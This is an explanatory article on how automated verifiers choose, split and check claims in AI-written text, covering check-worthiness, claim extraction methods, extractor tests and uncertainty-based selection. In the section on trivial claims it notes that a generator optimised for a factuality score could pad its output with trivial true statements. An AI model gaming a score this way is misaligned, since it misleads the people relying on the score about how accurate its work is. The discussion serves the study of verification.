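# The targeting problem in automated verification of model outputs

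## What a verifier must decide before it checks anything

Automated verification is the use of a computer program, now usually a second AI model, to check what an AI model has written. Better models have not removed the need for it. The company Vectara keeps a leaderboard of how often models add unsupported statements, or hallucinations, when they summarise a document. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites figures for October 2026 that put the rate for the latest releases from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI between 6.5 and 19.2 percent. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, had a lower rate than all four, at 5.6 percent.

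A program that checks a long text must choose which passages to examine and judge whether they are correct. Accurate judgment cannot make up for a poor choice of passages, because the program will miss any error in a passage it doesn't examine.

### A report and its checker

Deep research systems are AI agents that search the web and write long reports with citations. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had three such systems answer questions that PhD students posed in their own specialties, then had other AI agents check the reports. The model that writes the report is the *generator*, and the agent that accepts or rejects its statements is the *verifier*.

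Their own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, checks one sentence at a time. It reads the whole report for context, writes up to five search queries, summarises the documents it finds, and then rereads each document to answer follow-up questions about details the summary left out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it runs a second round. It then returns a verdict with a written rationale.

A *critic* instead states in words what is wrong with a text and where, so that the generator can use the criticism to revise it. When a model criticises and then rewrites its own output, perhaps several times, the process is called *self-refinement*.

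A *claim* is a single statement from the output that could be true or false. One report in the study, on measuring student engagement, has a sentence that makes at least four claims. It says that a 2022 study tried a questionnaire on 1,509 multilingual English learners, that the questionnaire's internal consistency was high (Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how closely the items are related, was 0.974), and that emotions about achievement predicted engagement. *Decomposition* is splitting a text into claims, and *selection* is choosing which claims to check. The *verification budget* is the limit on the number of checks or their total cost.

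### Three ways for an error to survive

Suppose the 0.974 is wrong because the cited paper reports that number for a different questionnaire. The mistake can reach the reader in three ways.

A verifier can miss an error because the decomposition step never extracts it as a claim. From a sentence describing a study, for example, an extractor might keep the sample size and the finding about emotions but drop the coefficient. Whole classes of statement can be missed this way. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing benchmarks for research reports often verify only statements that carry a citation, which leaves uncited falsehoods unchecked.

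A verifier may also list a claim but never select it for checking. A reliability coefficient looks like routine technical detail, so a verifier following a sensible selection rule would spend its budget on the headline finding instead.

The verifier may instead open the cited paper, find 0.974 there, and accept the claim. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined nine AI research agents and found that most of their unsupported numbers were real values from the agents' own files, attributed to the wrong experiment, metric or run. A verifier that checks only whether a value appears somewhere accepts almost all of these numbers.

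People also miss errors. Huang and colleagues hid 143 claims with known answers among those the PhD students had to check. Of these, 120 contained *injected errors*, which are planted deliberately, unlike the *natural errors* a model makes by itself. Working unaided, the students judged 60.8 percent of the 143 correctly. They got the other 56 wrong, and only 23 of the claims were sound, so they must have accepted at least 33 of the 120 false ones.

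A reader who sees no warning beside the coefficient cannot tell which of these things happened. The chance of catching the error is a simple product:

P(caught) = P(extracted) × P(selected, given extracted) × P(judged wrong, given selected)

This is the chain rule of probability, so the stages need not be independent, but each factor must describe the errors that reach that stage. If the errors that reach the verifier are fluent and confident, its score on a benchmark of clumsy planted errors is the wrong number to use in the formula.

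A verifier's *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong items that it accepts, so the chance that it judges a selected error wrong is one minus that rate. Its *false rejection rate* is the share of correct items that it rejects. A single accuracy figure hides the balance between the two. In the *DeepFact* tests, SAFE, an older checker that looks for support in search-result snippets, had an accuracy of 56 percent, and GPT-Researcher, a general research agent used as a verifier, had 69 percent. But the published precision and recall imply that SAFE accepted roughly 20 percent of the wrong claims, while GPT-Researcher accepted about three quarters of them. GPT-Researcher did better on correct claims, rejecting about 1 percent of them, against 59 percent for SAFE. DeepFact-Eval rejected 12 percent of the correct claims and accepted between 20 and 25 percent of the wrong ones.

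### Forty claims, four errors, ten checks

Take a report of 40 claims, 4 of them wrong, and a budget of 10 checks. The proportions are realistic. Wang and colleagues collected 900 reports from nine commercial systems in the second half of 2025. Depending on the system, their fact-checking agent found an average of 25 to 87 checkable statements per report and judged 1.8 to 9.1 of them wrong. (It could not settle another 4 to 17.)

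Suppose the decomposition finds all 40 claims and the verifier checks ten of them at random. On average, one of those ten will be wrong, and there is a 30 percent chance that none will be. The table compares this with a perfect judge and with a better choice of claims.

| Which ten claims | False acceptance rate | P(caught) | Errors caught, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5% | 1 × 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.24 | 0.95 |
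| Random | 0% | 1 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Ten that include 3 of the 4 errors | 20% | 1 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 | 2.4 |

Making the judge perfect would catch only 0.05 more errors. Choosing better claims to check more than doubles the number of errors caught, even with a judge that misses one error in five. If the decomposition had lost one error in four, the number caught would drop from 2.4 to 1.8, and no improvement to later steps could recover the missing claims.

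Selection also affects how often a rejection is correct. Suppose the verifier wrongly rejects 10 percent of correct claims. Ten random checks cover nine correct claims, so the verifier raises 0.9 false alarms for every 0.95 errors it catches, and about half of its warnings are mistaken. With the better selection, it raises 0.7 false alarms and catches 2.4 errors, so under a quarter of its warnings are mistaken.

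In *Epistemic Throughput*, You (2026) gives a general mathematical form to this kind of arrangement, in which a low-effort screen of many items is followed by a high-effort check of a few. If the screen carries no information, the checks find targets only at the rate they occur among all the items, here one in ten, so any higher rate has to come from the screen.

Sometimes a verifier should check all 40 claims. At the dollar or so per claim that DeepFact-Eval cost at the end of 2025, a full check comes to under fifty dollars, which is little for a report behind a medical guideline but expensive for a service that produces ten thousand reports a day. Some reports also hold hundreds of claims, and a hard claim can take a human expert hours to check. Checking generally costs more than writing. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent's check of a machine-written article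 cost twelve times as much as generating it, on average. Checking every claim also produces false alarms. A verifier with DeepFact-Eval's false rejection rate of 12 percent would reject about four of the 36 correct claims, as many as there are real errors.

### Check-worthiness, from debates to chatbots

Journalists faced this problem long before anyone had to check the output of language models. Organisations such as FactCheck.org and PolitiFact can investigate only a small part of what politicians say, and in the mid-2010s computer scientists began trying to automate the job of choosing which claims to check. The first system to do so was ClaimBuster. *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates* (2019) describes how it gave each sentence a score between 0 and 1 for how much it was worth checking.

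The scores were based on human labels. In *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims*, Arslan, Hassan and colleagues (2020) published 23,533 sentences that candidates spoke in US presidential debates between 1960 and 2016, each labeled non-factual, factual but unimportant, or check-worthy. "I think the Head Start program is a great program" is non-factual, while "I was Governor of Georgia for four years" is factual but unimportant. A figure for what Texas spends each year on uninsured people is check-worthy, because the general public would want to know whether it is true. About 24 percent of the sentences were labeled check-worthy.

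In 2018 the CheckThat! lab, a recurring evaluation at the European CLEF conference, held a contest in choosing which sentences to check. *Overview of the CLEF-2018 CheckThat! Lab* (Atanasova, Màrquez and colleagues, 2018) reports that teams had to rank sentences from debates and speeches, placing those that FactCheck.org had challenged at the top. Only 282 of the 8,946 English sentences had been challenged. The best run reached a mean average precision of 0.18, where 1 means that every check-worthy sentence ranks above all the others, compared with 0.05 for random order.

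Much stronger models have not solved check-worthiness detection. Amatya, V and Setty (2026), in *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on ClaimBuster's 2016 debates. On the check-worthy class, the models had F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.69 and 0.63. The target itself is probably part of the difficulty. Majer and Šnajder (2024), in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, separate whether a sentence states a fact from whether the fact matters, and the answer to the second question is subjective, depends on context and changes over time. Fact-checkers still need that answer. Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026), in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, keep check-worthiness as the first step of their pipeline and define it as whether human effort should go into checking a claim.

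Model output fits this scheme poorly, partly because too much of it qualifies as check-worthy. In *WildClaims*, Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues (2025) applied check-worthiness methods to 3,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Depending on the method, between 33 and 92 percent of the extracted claims qualified, compared with 3 percent of the sentences in the 2018 contest. A filter that passes nine claims in ten saves little work. The stricter filters missed many claims that human labelers considered check-worthy; across all the methods, the share found ranged from 47 to 95 percent. Research reports are probably harder still, because the numbers, dates and names that help identify check-worthy sentences in a debate appear throughout a report.

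Public interest is also a poor guide to where a model goes wrong. One user in the *WildClaims* data asked for a fake lawsuit over two dollars, and ChatGPT based it on a "Torture Act" that does not exist. Public interest would not have led a fact-checker to that claim. A selection rule for model output needs to estimate how likely a claim is to be wrong, as well as how important it is. *DeepFact* accordingly gave its PhD students 40 claims per report, sampled for both importance and risk. A checker of model output has an advantage over a checker of politicians' claims here, because it can ask the generator the same question twenty times and see whether the answer changes. An *uncertainty signal* is any such measurement of the generator that helps to estimate how likely a claim is to be wrong.

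A verifier must also decide what units to rank. Early systems scored the sentences of debate transcripts. If a system extracts claims instead, the results depend on the extractor. Joko and colleagues ran two extractors over the same 7,587 ChatGPT replies; the first returned 31,108 claims and the second 90,797. The first found at least one claim in 45 percent of the conversations, and the second in 79 percent. For at least a third of the conversations, the choice of extractor therefore determined whether there was anything to check.

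## Splitting an output into claims

The usual way to check a long answer, called *decompose-then-verify*, is to split it into claims, search for evidence on each, and judge them separately. How a system splits the text affects both the number of claims and the final score. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) scored the same set of machine-written biographies using five ways of splitting and rewriting the text. The average share of claims that passed ranged from 33.0 to 47.7 percent.

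### The steps on a short paragraph

The following paragraph is adapted from an example that Wanner and colleagues use:

> Liam Neeson is an actor from Northern Ireland. He became famous in 1995 for his starring role in the film *Schindler's List*, which Steven Spielberg directed. It remains his most moving performance.

The date is wrong, since the film came out in 1993. A language model that splits the paragraph might return seven claims:

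1. Liam Neeson is an actor.
2. Liam Neeson is from Northern Ireland.
3. He became famous in 1995.
4. He had the starring role in *Schindler's List*.
5. *Schindler's List* is a film.
6. Steven Spielberg directed *Schindler's List*.
7. It remains his most moving performance.

The next step makes each claim understandable without the rest of the text, which researchers call *decontextualisation*. A search engine that receives only "He became famous in 1995" cannot tell who "he" is, so the model replaces the pronoun with Neeson's name. The system then drops whatever nobody could check. Claim 7 is an opinion, so six claims remain. (Some systems filter out opinions before they split.)

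VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) then retrieves evidence by sending each claim to Google as a search query and keeping up to ten results. A verifier reads the results and labels the claim supported or unsupported. "Unsupported" rarely means that the evidence contradicts the claim. When annotators compared 320 claims with their search results, they found support for 55 percent and a contradiction for only 2.8 percent. The results were inconclusive for the other 42 percent.

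The last step combines the verdicts. The simplest summary is the share of supported claims. If the verifier rejects the date and accepts the rest, the paragraph scores five out of six, or 83 percent.

Some applications need a single yes or no for the whole text. A strict rule accepts the text only if every claim passes, but this makes false rejections more likely as the number of claims grows. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct claims and its mistakes are independent, it has a 26 percent chance of rejecting a fully correct text with six claims and a 79 percent chance of rejecting one with thirty claims.

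*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) uses a softer rule. Its verifiers give each claim a score between 0 and 1, and the text passes if the harmonic mean of the scores is above 0.5. Suppose the wrong date scores 0.05 and the other five claims score 0.95. The mean is 0.24, so the text fails. With 29 other claims scoring 0.95 instead of five, the mean is 0.59 and the text passes despite the same error.

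### From FActScore to Claimify

Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023 to measure how much of a machine-written biography is true. It splits the biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and reports the percentage that Wikipedia supports. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) count 26 to 41 such facts in a biography of 110 to 150 words, about one for every four words. Checking each fact against five documents means 130 to 205 checks for one short text.

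FActScore's splitting prompt is suited almost entirely to biographies. It also leaves pronouns in place, so a claim can begin with "His notable film credits" without identifying the actor. Jerry Wei and colleagues extended the method to other subjects in SAFE, the search-based checker from the *DeepFact* tests, which they published in 2024. They added a step that rewrites vague references and another that discards irrelevant claims.

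Song and colleagues found that SAFE's relevance step threw out some claims that a verifier could have checked. They also found that SAFE extracted personal remarks such as "My grandpa assembled a TV" and split sentences into overlapping claims. From one sentence about Longwood House, it produced four claims: that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world.

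VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which it defines as descriptions of a single event or state with the details, such as time and place, that identify it. The model sees up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one sentence after, so it can resolve pronouns in the same pass. VeriScore found 2.31 claims per sentence in answers to non-fiction prompts and 0.03 in short stories. Three annotators preferred its claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgments, but their instructions favoured lists with little unverifiable content, which VeriScore was designed to produce.

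Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, addressed a different weakness, which is that an extractor has to guess when a sentence has two readings. Their system, Claimify, works in three stages. The stage they call Selection removes uncheckable content from each sentence, and discards the sentence if nothing is left. (It does not rank claims for checking, which is what "selection" means elsewhere here.)

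Claimify's second stage, Disambiguation, checks for unclear references and for grammar that allows more than one meaning. For example, a sentence might credit AI with advancing renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B. This could mean that both companies advanced in both fields, or that each advanced in one. If the surrounding text would lead most readers to the same interpretation, Claimify rewrites the sentence to make that interpretation explicit. Otherwise, it extracts no claims from the sentence. The third stage splits the remaining sentences into claims and puts any inferred context in square brackets.

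Claimify discards a sentence if part of it is unclear, which prevents the verifier from judging a statement that the generator never made. But any errors in the clear parts of the sentence then go unchecked. Depending on the underlying model, Claimify discarded between 2.4 and 5.4 percent of sentences for this reason. It labels these sentences, so a verifier could at least show the reader which ones it skipped.

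### How small a claim should be

Splitting an output into atomic facts has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a claim that California and New York banned plastic bags. It can be split into one claim per state, and further splitting could produce "California exists".

Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measure the size of a claim by its *atomicity*, the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts it contains. A claim with one fact has an atomicity of 0, and a claim with four has an atomicity of 2. They gave claims of different sizes to several verifiers, and each was most confident at a different size. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with retrieved evidence was most confident on claims with one fact, while a smaller T5 model trained for fact-checking was most confident on claims with four.

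Experiments give mixed results on whether splitting improves accuracy. Tang and colleagues tested it on ten datasets in which people had labeled sentences as supported or unsupported by a given document. They had each verifier judge whole sentences, then split the sentences into facts (typically two to four) and accepted a sentence only if every fact passed. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on supported and unsupported items, so that guessing scores 50 percent. GPT-4 rose from 75.3 to 75.6 percent, while their own small model, MiniCheck-FT5, fell from 74.7 to 73.3. The other verifiers' scores changed by between −3.3 and +1.2 points. Splitting cost two to four times as much as judging whole sentences, and they advise against it until someone shows a clear gain in accuracy.

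That advice has limits. The verifiers in this test already had the right document, and Tang and colleagues say splitting may still be necessary to find evidence. Scoring verifiers on a single verdict per sentence also gives them no credit for locating the error, even though it is more useful for an editor to know that the date is wrong than to know that something in the sentence is.

Hu and colleagues included the search for evidence and found that the effect of splitting depends on both the verifier and the splitter. On claims from Wikipedia, FActScore's splitting raised the balanced accuracy of AlignScore, a weak verifier, from 54.8 to 56.9 percent, but lowered a stronger MiniCheck model's from 80.0 to 71.1 percent. On ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3 percent without splitting, 67.3 percent with VeriScore's claims and 57.9 percent with FActScore's.

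They explain this with a simple model of accuracy:

A(whole) = A(k₀) × (1 − e)

A(split) = A(k₁) × (1 − E₁) × (1 − E₂)

Here A(k) is the verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity k. The original text has complexity k₀, and its pieces have a lower average complexity k₁. A single search introduces errors at rate e, splitting introduces them at rate E₁, and the searches for all the pieces combined introduce them at rate E₂.

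Invented numbers show how splitting can help a weak verifier and hurt a strong one. Suppose one search lowers accuracy by 5 percent, while splitting and the extra searches together lower it by 15 percent. If splitting raises a weak verifier's A from 0.60 to 0.80, its final accuracy rises from 0.57 to 0.68. If splitting raises a strong verifier's A from 0.85 to 0.90, its final accuracy falls from 0.81 to 0.77. Hu and colleagues did not measure the error rates separately, so their model explains the pattern but does not predict when a particular system should split.

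They tested the effect of length directly by joining single-sentence claims from Microsoft Copilot's answers into texts of one to nine sentences and telling GPT-4o how many pieces to split each text into. On one-sentence texts, the verifier's F1 score fell from 0.94 unsplit to 0.85 with nine pieces. On nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 unsplit to 0.73 with six pieces, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. The best number of pieces never exceeded the number of sentences. A long report therefore needs splitting, but pieces of about a sentence, like those DeepFact-Eval checks, look like a safer default than atomic facts.

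### Learning where to split

Because the best claim size varies by verifier, Lu and colleagues trained a small network to choose the size. Their method, *dynamic decomposition*, uses the current list of claims to decide whether to split a claim again or leave it alone. The network learns by reinforcement, and its reward is the change in the verifier's confidence after each split.

The reported average gain in accuracy is 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1, but it covers only claims of two or four facts from biographies by Perplexity AI, a search-based chatbot. Even after the gain, accuracy was below 0.5 in four of the six test settings, which is worse than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. On ChatGPT's biographies, the method did worse than the average of four fixed prompts in five of six settings. With four-fact claims and retrieved evidence, for example, it scored 0.65, while the fixed prompts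 scored between 0.81 and 0.89. The verifier's confidence still rose on these claims, so training on confidence evidently produced claims that the verifier judged with high confidence, whether or not its judgments were correct.

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, ran dynamic decomposition on Copilot's long answers. It produced fewer than two claims per answer, and the verifier accepted 92 percent of the answers that contained unsupported material. A search on a large chunk of mostly correct text tends to return evidence for the correct parts, so the verifier can miss the unsupported ones.

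Magomere and colleagues trained their own splitter, an 8-billion-parameter model, first to imitate a much larger one. They then rewarded it for claims that lead the verifier to the right verdict and for claims that pass a quality checklist. When they dropped the checklist and rewarded only the verifier's accuracy and correct formatting, the model made fewer and coarser claims, and on a dataset unlike its training data it did worse than with no training.

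The full method averaged 71.8 percent on macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported items) across six test settings. The same 8-billion-parameter model scored 69.8 with VeriScore's prompt and 65.5 with FActScore's. FActScore's prompt produced 23 claims per text, against 8 for the trained splitter, but the extra checks did not improve the score. The two-point gain over VeriScore is modest, however, and with the trained splitter the verifier still accepted half of the unsupported Copilot answers.

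### Matching evidence to claims

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies disagreed because they handled evidence differently. If a system splits a claim into three parts but gives the verifier the same articles for each part, the verifier must still work out which passages are relevant to which part.

One study split 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news into 1,169 parts. Annotators marked whether each part was true and which sentences in the news coverage showed this. The language model Qwen3-14B then judged the whole rumours under several conditions.

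| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts, with all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| Parts, with all the evidence repeated, and human verdicts on each part | 0.587 |
| Parts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Parts, each with its own evidence, and human verdicts on each part | 0.627 |

Matched evidence gave the best result only when the model also received a human verdict on every part. A real verifier has to produce those verdicts itself. Without human verdicts, matched evidence scored slightly below no splitting. When Qwen predicted the verdicts itself, the score was 0.596 with matched evidence, within one standard deviation of the unsplit score, and 0.434 with repeated evidence.

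So the experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Wrong verdicts on the parts do much more damage when the evidence is poorly matched, but well-matched evidence helps only if the verdicts are reliable. All these results come from one model. On MMM-Fact, a larger collection of claims from many subjects, splitting claims with repeated evidence and no verdicts on the parts lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

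### What splitting loses

Hu and colleagues examined cases in which a verifier judged the whole text correctly but made a mistake after it was split into claims. Some extractors left out important content. VeriScore, for instance, skipped a sentence about what the success of the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, would depend on. FActScore more often cut simple statements into redundant or ambiguous fragments. Much of this can be fixed. When a model looked for such errors and redid the split, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on ChatGPT answers, using FActScore's claims, rose from 57.9 to 67.0 percent.

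Links between claims are harder to preserve. In the Neeson paragraph, the date is wrong because it is tied to *Schindler's List*. After the split, the claim is only that Neeson became famous in 1995. A search for his name and that year will find *Rob Roy*, a 1995 film in which he played the lead, so a verifier could reasonably accept the claim.

Some statements consist almost entirely of such links. Song and colleagues give the example that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct, a point that is lost if the statement is split into smaller pieces. To reduce this loss, Magomere and colleagues built a splitter that lists the relationships in a sentence, such as cause, time, comparison and attribution, before it writes any claims.

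Putting context back can also cause errors. Wanner and colleagues describe a false text that calls Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors of 1930s cinema. The fragment "He was a director" is true of Tarantino, but rewriting it to stand alone turns it into the false claim that he was an influential 1930s director. The rewritten claim doesn't indicate which part the verifier should judge. In their solution, DnDScore, the verifier receives both versions and is instructed to judge the short one, using the long one only as context. The biographies scored higher under this method, but that isn't evidence that the scores were more accurate.

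A claim can also contain an unstated assumption. In *If We May De-Presuppose*, Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025) give the example that a Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928. The question "Which Bollywood movie won?" assumes that there was an Oscar that year, but the first ceremony took place in 1929. Their method turns a claim into questions, then rewrites the questions to remove such assumptions, so that the verifier first checks whether there was an Oscar in 1928.

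Most of the benefit came from the questions, which raised balanced accuracy on Wikipedia claims by 1.0 to 4.8 points, depending on the prompt. The further step of removing the assumptions lowered accuracy on these claims with two of the three prompts and raised it slightly with the third. On biomedical claims, that step added at most one point.

Splitting may have helped here because the verifier still judged the claim as a whole. It used the questions as a guide while reading the full claim and all the evidence, so it could take into account the links between the claim's parts. When Roy Dipta and Ferraro added a step that answered each question first, accuracy often fell.

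No extraction method can catch a misleading omission, because the missing fact is not in the text. Suppose a summary of a drug trial says that 60 percent of patients who took the drug recovered within a week, but does not mention that 60 percent of those on a placebo did too. Every claim in the summary is true, so it gets a perfect score. An AI-written medical note that omits an allergy has the same defect.

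Finding such a gap requires some idea of what the text should have contained. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to research reports. The benchmark checks individual claims and also has a language model grade the whole report on 101 fixed points, using a specialist's notes on what a good answer to that question must cover. The paper compares the grades of five models with those of human experts on 45 reports. The average correlation was 0.63 when the models graded only overall quality, and 0.73 when they used the full list and the notes. The correlation between two human experts was 0.81. These figures measure agreement on quality in general, not how often the models notice a misleading omission. A specialist must also write notes for every question, which is practical for a benchmark of 50 tasks but not for a chatbot's daily output.

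### Trivial claims and inflated scores

If a score is the percentage of claims that are supported, and every claim counts equally, trivial claims can raise it. A biography with ten substantive claims, six of them supported, scores 60 percent. Adding ten statements as trivial as "Liam Neeson is a person" raises the score to 16 out of 20, or 80 percent, although the original claims are no more accurate. A generator trained to maximise the score could learn to add such statements.

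An extractor can produce the same effect even if the generator does not. SAFE once extracted the claim "3.2 is a number". When Magomere and colleagues rated the output of several splitters by hand, almost all of FActScore's claim sets contained overlapping claims, and its output included statements such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date".

Core, a method that Zhengping Jiang and colleagues published in 2024, filters claims before verification, keeping those that are informative and do not repeat one another. As Lu and colleagues describe it, Core measures informativeness against a list of "bleached" claims that would be true of almost any subject, such as that the person exists. A claim that follows from the list tells the reader almost nothing, so Core would remove "Liam Neeson is a person" but keep "Liam Neeson is from Northern Ireland". Its rule against repetition deals with overlaps like the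 four claims about Longwood House.

Wanner and colleagues applied Core to their biographies. With plain splitting, it cut the average from 43 claims per biography to 24, but the score barely moved, from 33.0 to 32.3 percent. The largest drop for any way of splitting was 3.7 points. In ordinary biographies, then, the redundant claims were true about as often as the others, and inflation is mainly a danger when someone optimises a text for the score. The saving in checks is more useful. Almost half of the verifier's work had gone into claims that added little. (Core does not weight claims by importance, and an informative claim can still be an unimportant one.)

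### Testing an extractor

Metropolitansky and Larson propose testing an extractor on three properties. One is *entailment*, which requires every claim taken from a sentence to be true if the sentence is true.

Extractors can also be judged on *coverage*, the share of the checkable information that ends up in the claims. Earlier tests usually checked only whether the extractor found something in each sentence that contained a fact, which is too lenient. Suppose a sentence says that the iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes. An extractor that returns "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" would pass, even though it lost both numbers. A stricter test breaks the sentence into separate pieces of information, marks which ones are checkable, and counts how many of those the claims include.

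The remaining property is independence from context. Suppose John Smith supports government regulation in a podcast about electric vehicles, and the extractor writes "John Smith supports government regulations". The claim reads well by itself, but a search might find him opposing regulation of healthcare, and the verifier would then reject it. To detect this, the test adds all the available context to the claim and runs the search and the verifier on both versions. The claim fails if the verdicts differ. It also fails if both versions pass but the evidence found for the original does not support the version with context. For example, if the claim is about a political adviser named Miller, the "architect" of a policy, the search might find a Miller who designs buildings.

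One study ran four extractors on 396 answers from Copilot, using GPT-4o throughout. DnD, a method from Wanner and colleagues, splits an answer into claims and rewrites them in a single prompt.

| Extractor | Claims that follow from the source | Checkable information captured | Claims that pass the context test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 80.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 79.3% |
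| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 78.7% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 78.6% |

The middle column gives estimates of P(extracted), the first factor in the chance of catching an error. In the earlier example of a report with four wrong claims, VeriScore would miss an average of 1.8 of them before any checking began, and Claimify would miss 0.5. These figures assume that extractors miss wrong statements as often as correct ones, which may not be true. DnD captures the most, but about one in nine of its claims does not follow from the source, so the verifier may reject statements that the generator never made. About a fifth of each extractor's claims fail the context test.

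Claimify has the best overall balance in this comparison, but its own developers ran the test, and they used a single dataset. They also tested the system with one stage removed at a time. The full system scored 83.7 percent on a combined measure of including checkable information and leaving out the rest, compared with 75.9 percent without Disambiguation and 54.4 percent without Selection.

Research reports are longer and denser than chatbot answers. For *DEER*, Han and colleagues had experts list the claims in sample reports, then used a language model to judge how many of them an automatic extractor had covered. GPT-5.2 covered 96.3 percent when given ten sentences at a time. GPT-5-mini covered 90.7 percent when given twenty, at about a sixteenth of the cost. The benchmark uses the cheaper setting. The true share of missed claims may be higher than 9.3 percent, because GPT-5-mini extracted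 5.2 claims per paragraph where the experts found 7.2, and a lenient judge could count a broad claim as covering several precise ones.

More claims drop out after extraction. *DEER* sorts the extracted claims into six types and checks only three of those types against evidence. The checked claims include many that have no citation of their own but can be traced to an earlier sentence that has one. In an example about solar cells, a sentence on why efficiency improved inherits the citation from the sentence before it. Another claim in the passage is that the new panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane, but no earlier sentence gives a source for this, so *DEER* classifies the claim as having no source and does not check it.

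## Choosing claims by the model's own uncertainty

One way to choose which claims to check is to start with those the generator was least certain about. Language models often assign lower probabilities to details they make up, and they often produce different details when asked again. A program can measure both without looking anything up.

How much of a model's uncertainty a verifier can measure depends on its access to the model. Anyone can ask a chatbot the same question twice and compare the answers. Some commercial services also return the probability of each word, but only people who run the model themselves can see its internal activations.

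### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, then picks one. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses two examples to explain why these probabilities might reveal errors. A model that has seen many texts about Lionel Messi gives "footballer" a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a". After "John Smith is a", it spreads the probability over many professions, and the one it picks is likely to be wrong.

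They score a sentence of J tokens by the average or the maximum of the negative log probabilities, where a higher score means less certainty:

average = −(1/J) × Σ log pⱼ

maximum = the largest value of −log pⱼ

Ranking sentences by the average negative log-probability of their tokens can give very different results from ranking them by the maximum. Suppose one sentence has 19 tokens with a probability of 0.95 and a one-token date with a probability of 0.10, while another has 20 tokens that each have a probability of 0.85. Both sentences have an average of 0.16, but the maximum is 2.30 for the first and 0.16 for the second, so only the maximum can be used to pick out the sentence with the uncertain date.

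Annotators found errors in 73 percent of 1,908 sentences that GPT-3 wrote in the style of Wikipedia. When Manakul and colleagues ranked the sentences by token probability, the average precision was about 83 percent, compared with 73 percent for a random order. The gain is limited partly because token probabilities also reflect word choice. If "film" and "movie" fit equally well, neither gets a high probability, even if the fact is certain.

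A verifier can also ask the model how confident it is, but the confidence it reports tends to be too high. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge claims from the HoVER dataset and rate its confidence from 0 to 1. Checking each HoVER claim requires facts from several Wikipedia pages. They grouped the answers by confidence and compared each group's confidence with its accuracy. The average gap, known as the *expected calibration error*, was 39 percentage points.

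Prompting alone does not reliably remove a model's overconfidence, but training can help. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment that trained GPT-3 to attach a probability to each answer, with its actual accuracy on groups of similar questions as the target.

P(True), which Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimates a model's confidence without asking it to state a number. The program shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and records the probability the model assigns to the token "A".

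### Asking the same question again

SelfCheckGPT needs only the generator's text. It sends the original prompt 20 more times, with random sampling, and compares each sentence of the first answer with all 20 new answers. In one version, it prompts a language model to check whether each new answer supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the average is the sentence's score. If 15 of the new answers support a sentence and five don't, the sentence scores 0.25. Another version uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one text follows from another or contradicts it.

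*FactSelfCheck* (2025) applies the same idea to single facts instead of sentences, and reports that this makes it easier to correct the errors afterwards. Working at this level of detail requires more comparisons. Checking a report with 40 claims against 20 new drafts takes 800 comparisons before the verifier consults any sources.

*Semantic entropy*, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, measures how widely the sampled answers are spread over different meanings. An NLI model puts two answers in the same group if each follows from the other. If q_c is the share of answers in group c, the entropy in bits is

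H = −Σ q_c log₂ q_c

Suppose a verifier turns the wrong date in the Neeson paragraph into a question about when he became famous for *Schindler's List*. Five samples return "1993", "in 1993", "1993, when the film came out", "1994" and "1995". The first three have the same meaning, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2:

H = 0.44 + 0.46 + 0.46 ≈ 1.37 bits

The entropy of five sampled answers can range from 0 bits, when they all agree, to 2.32 bits, when they are all different (*Do small language models know what they don't know?*, 2026). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked for a date three times and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates. Their entropy is 1.58 bits, the maximum for three samples.

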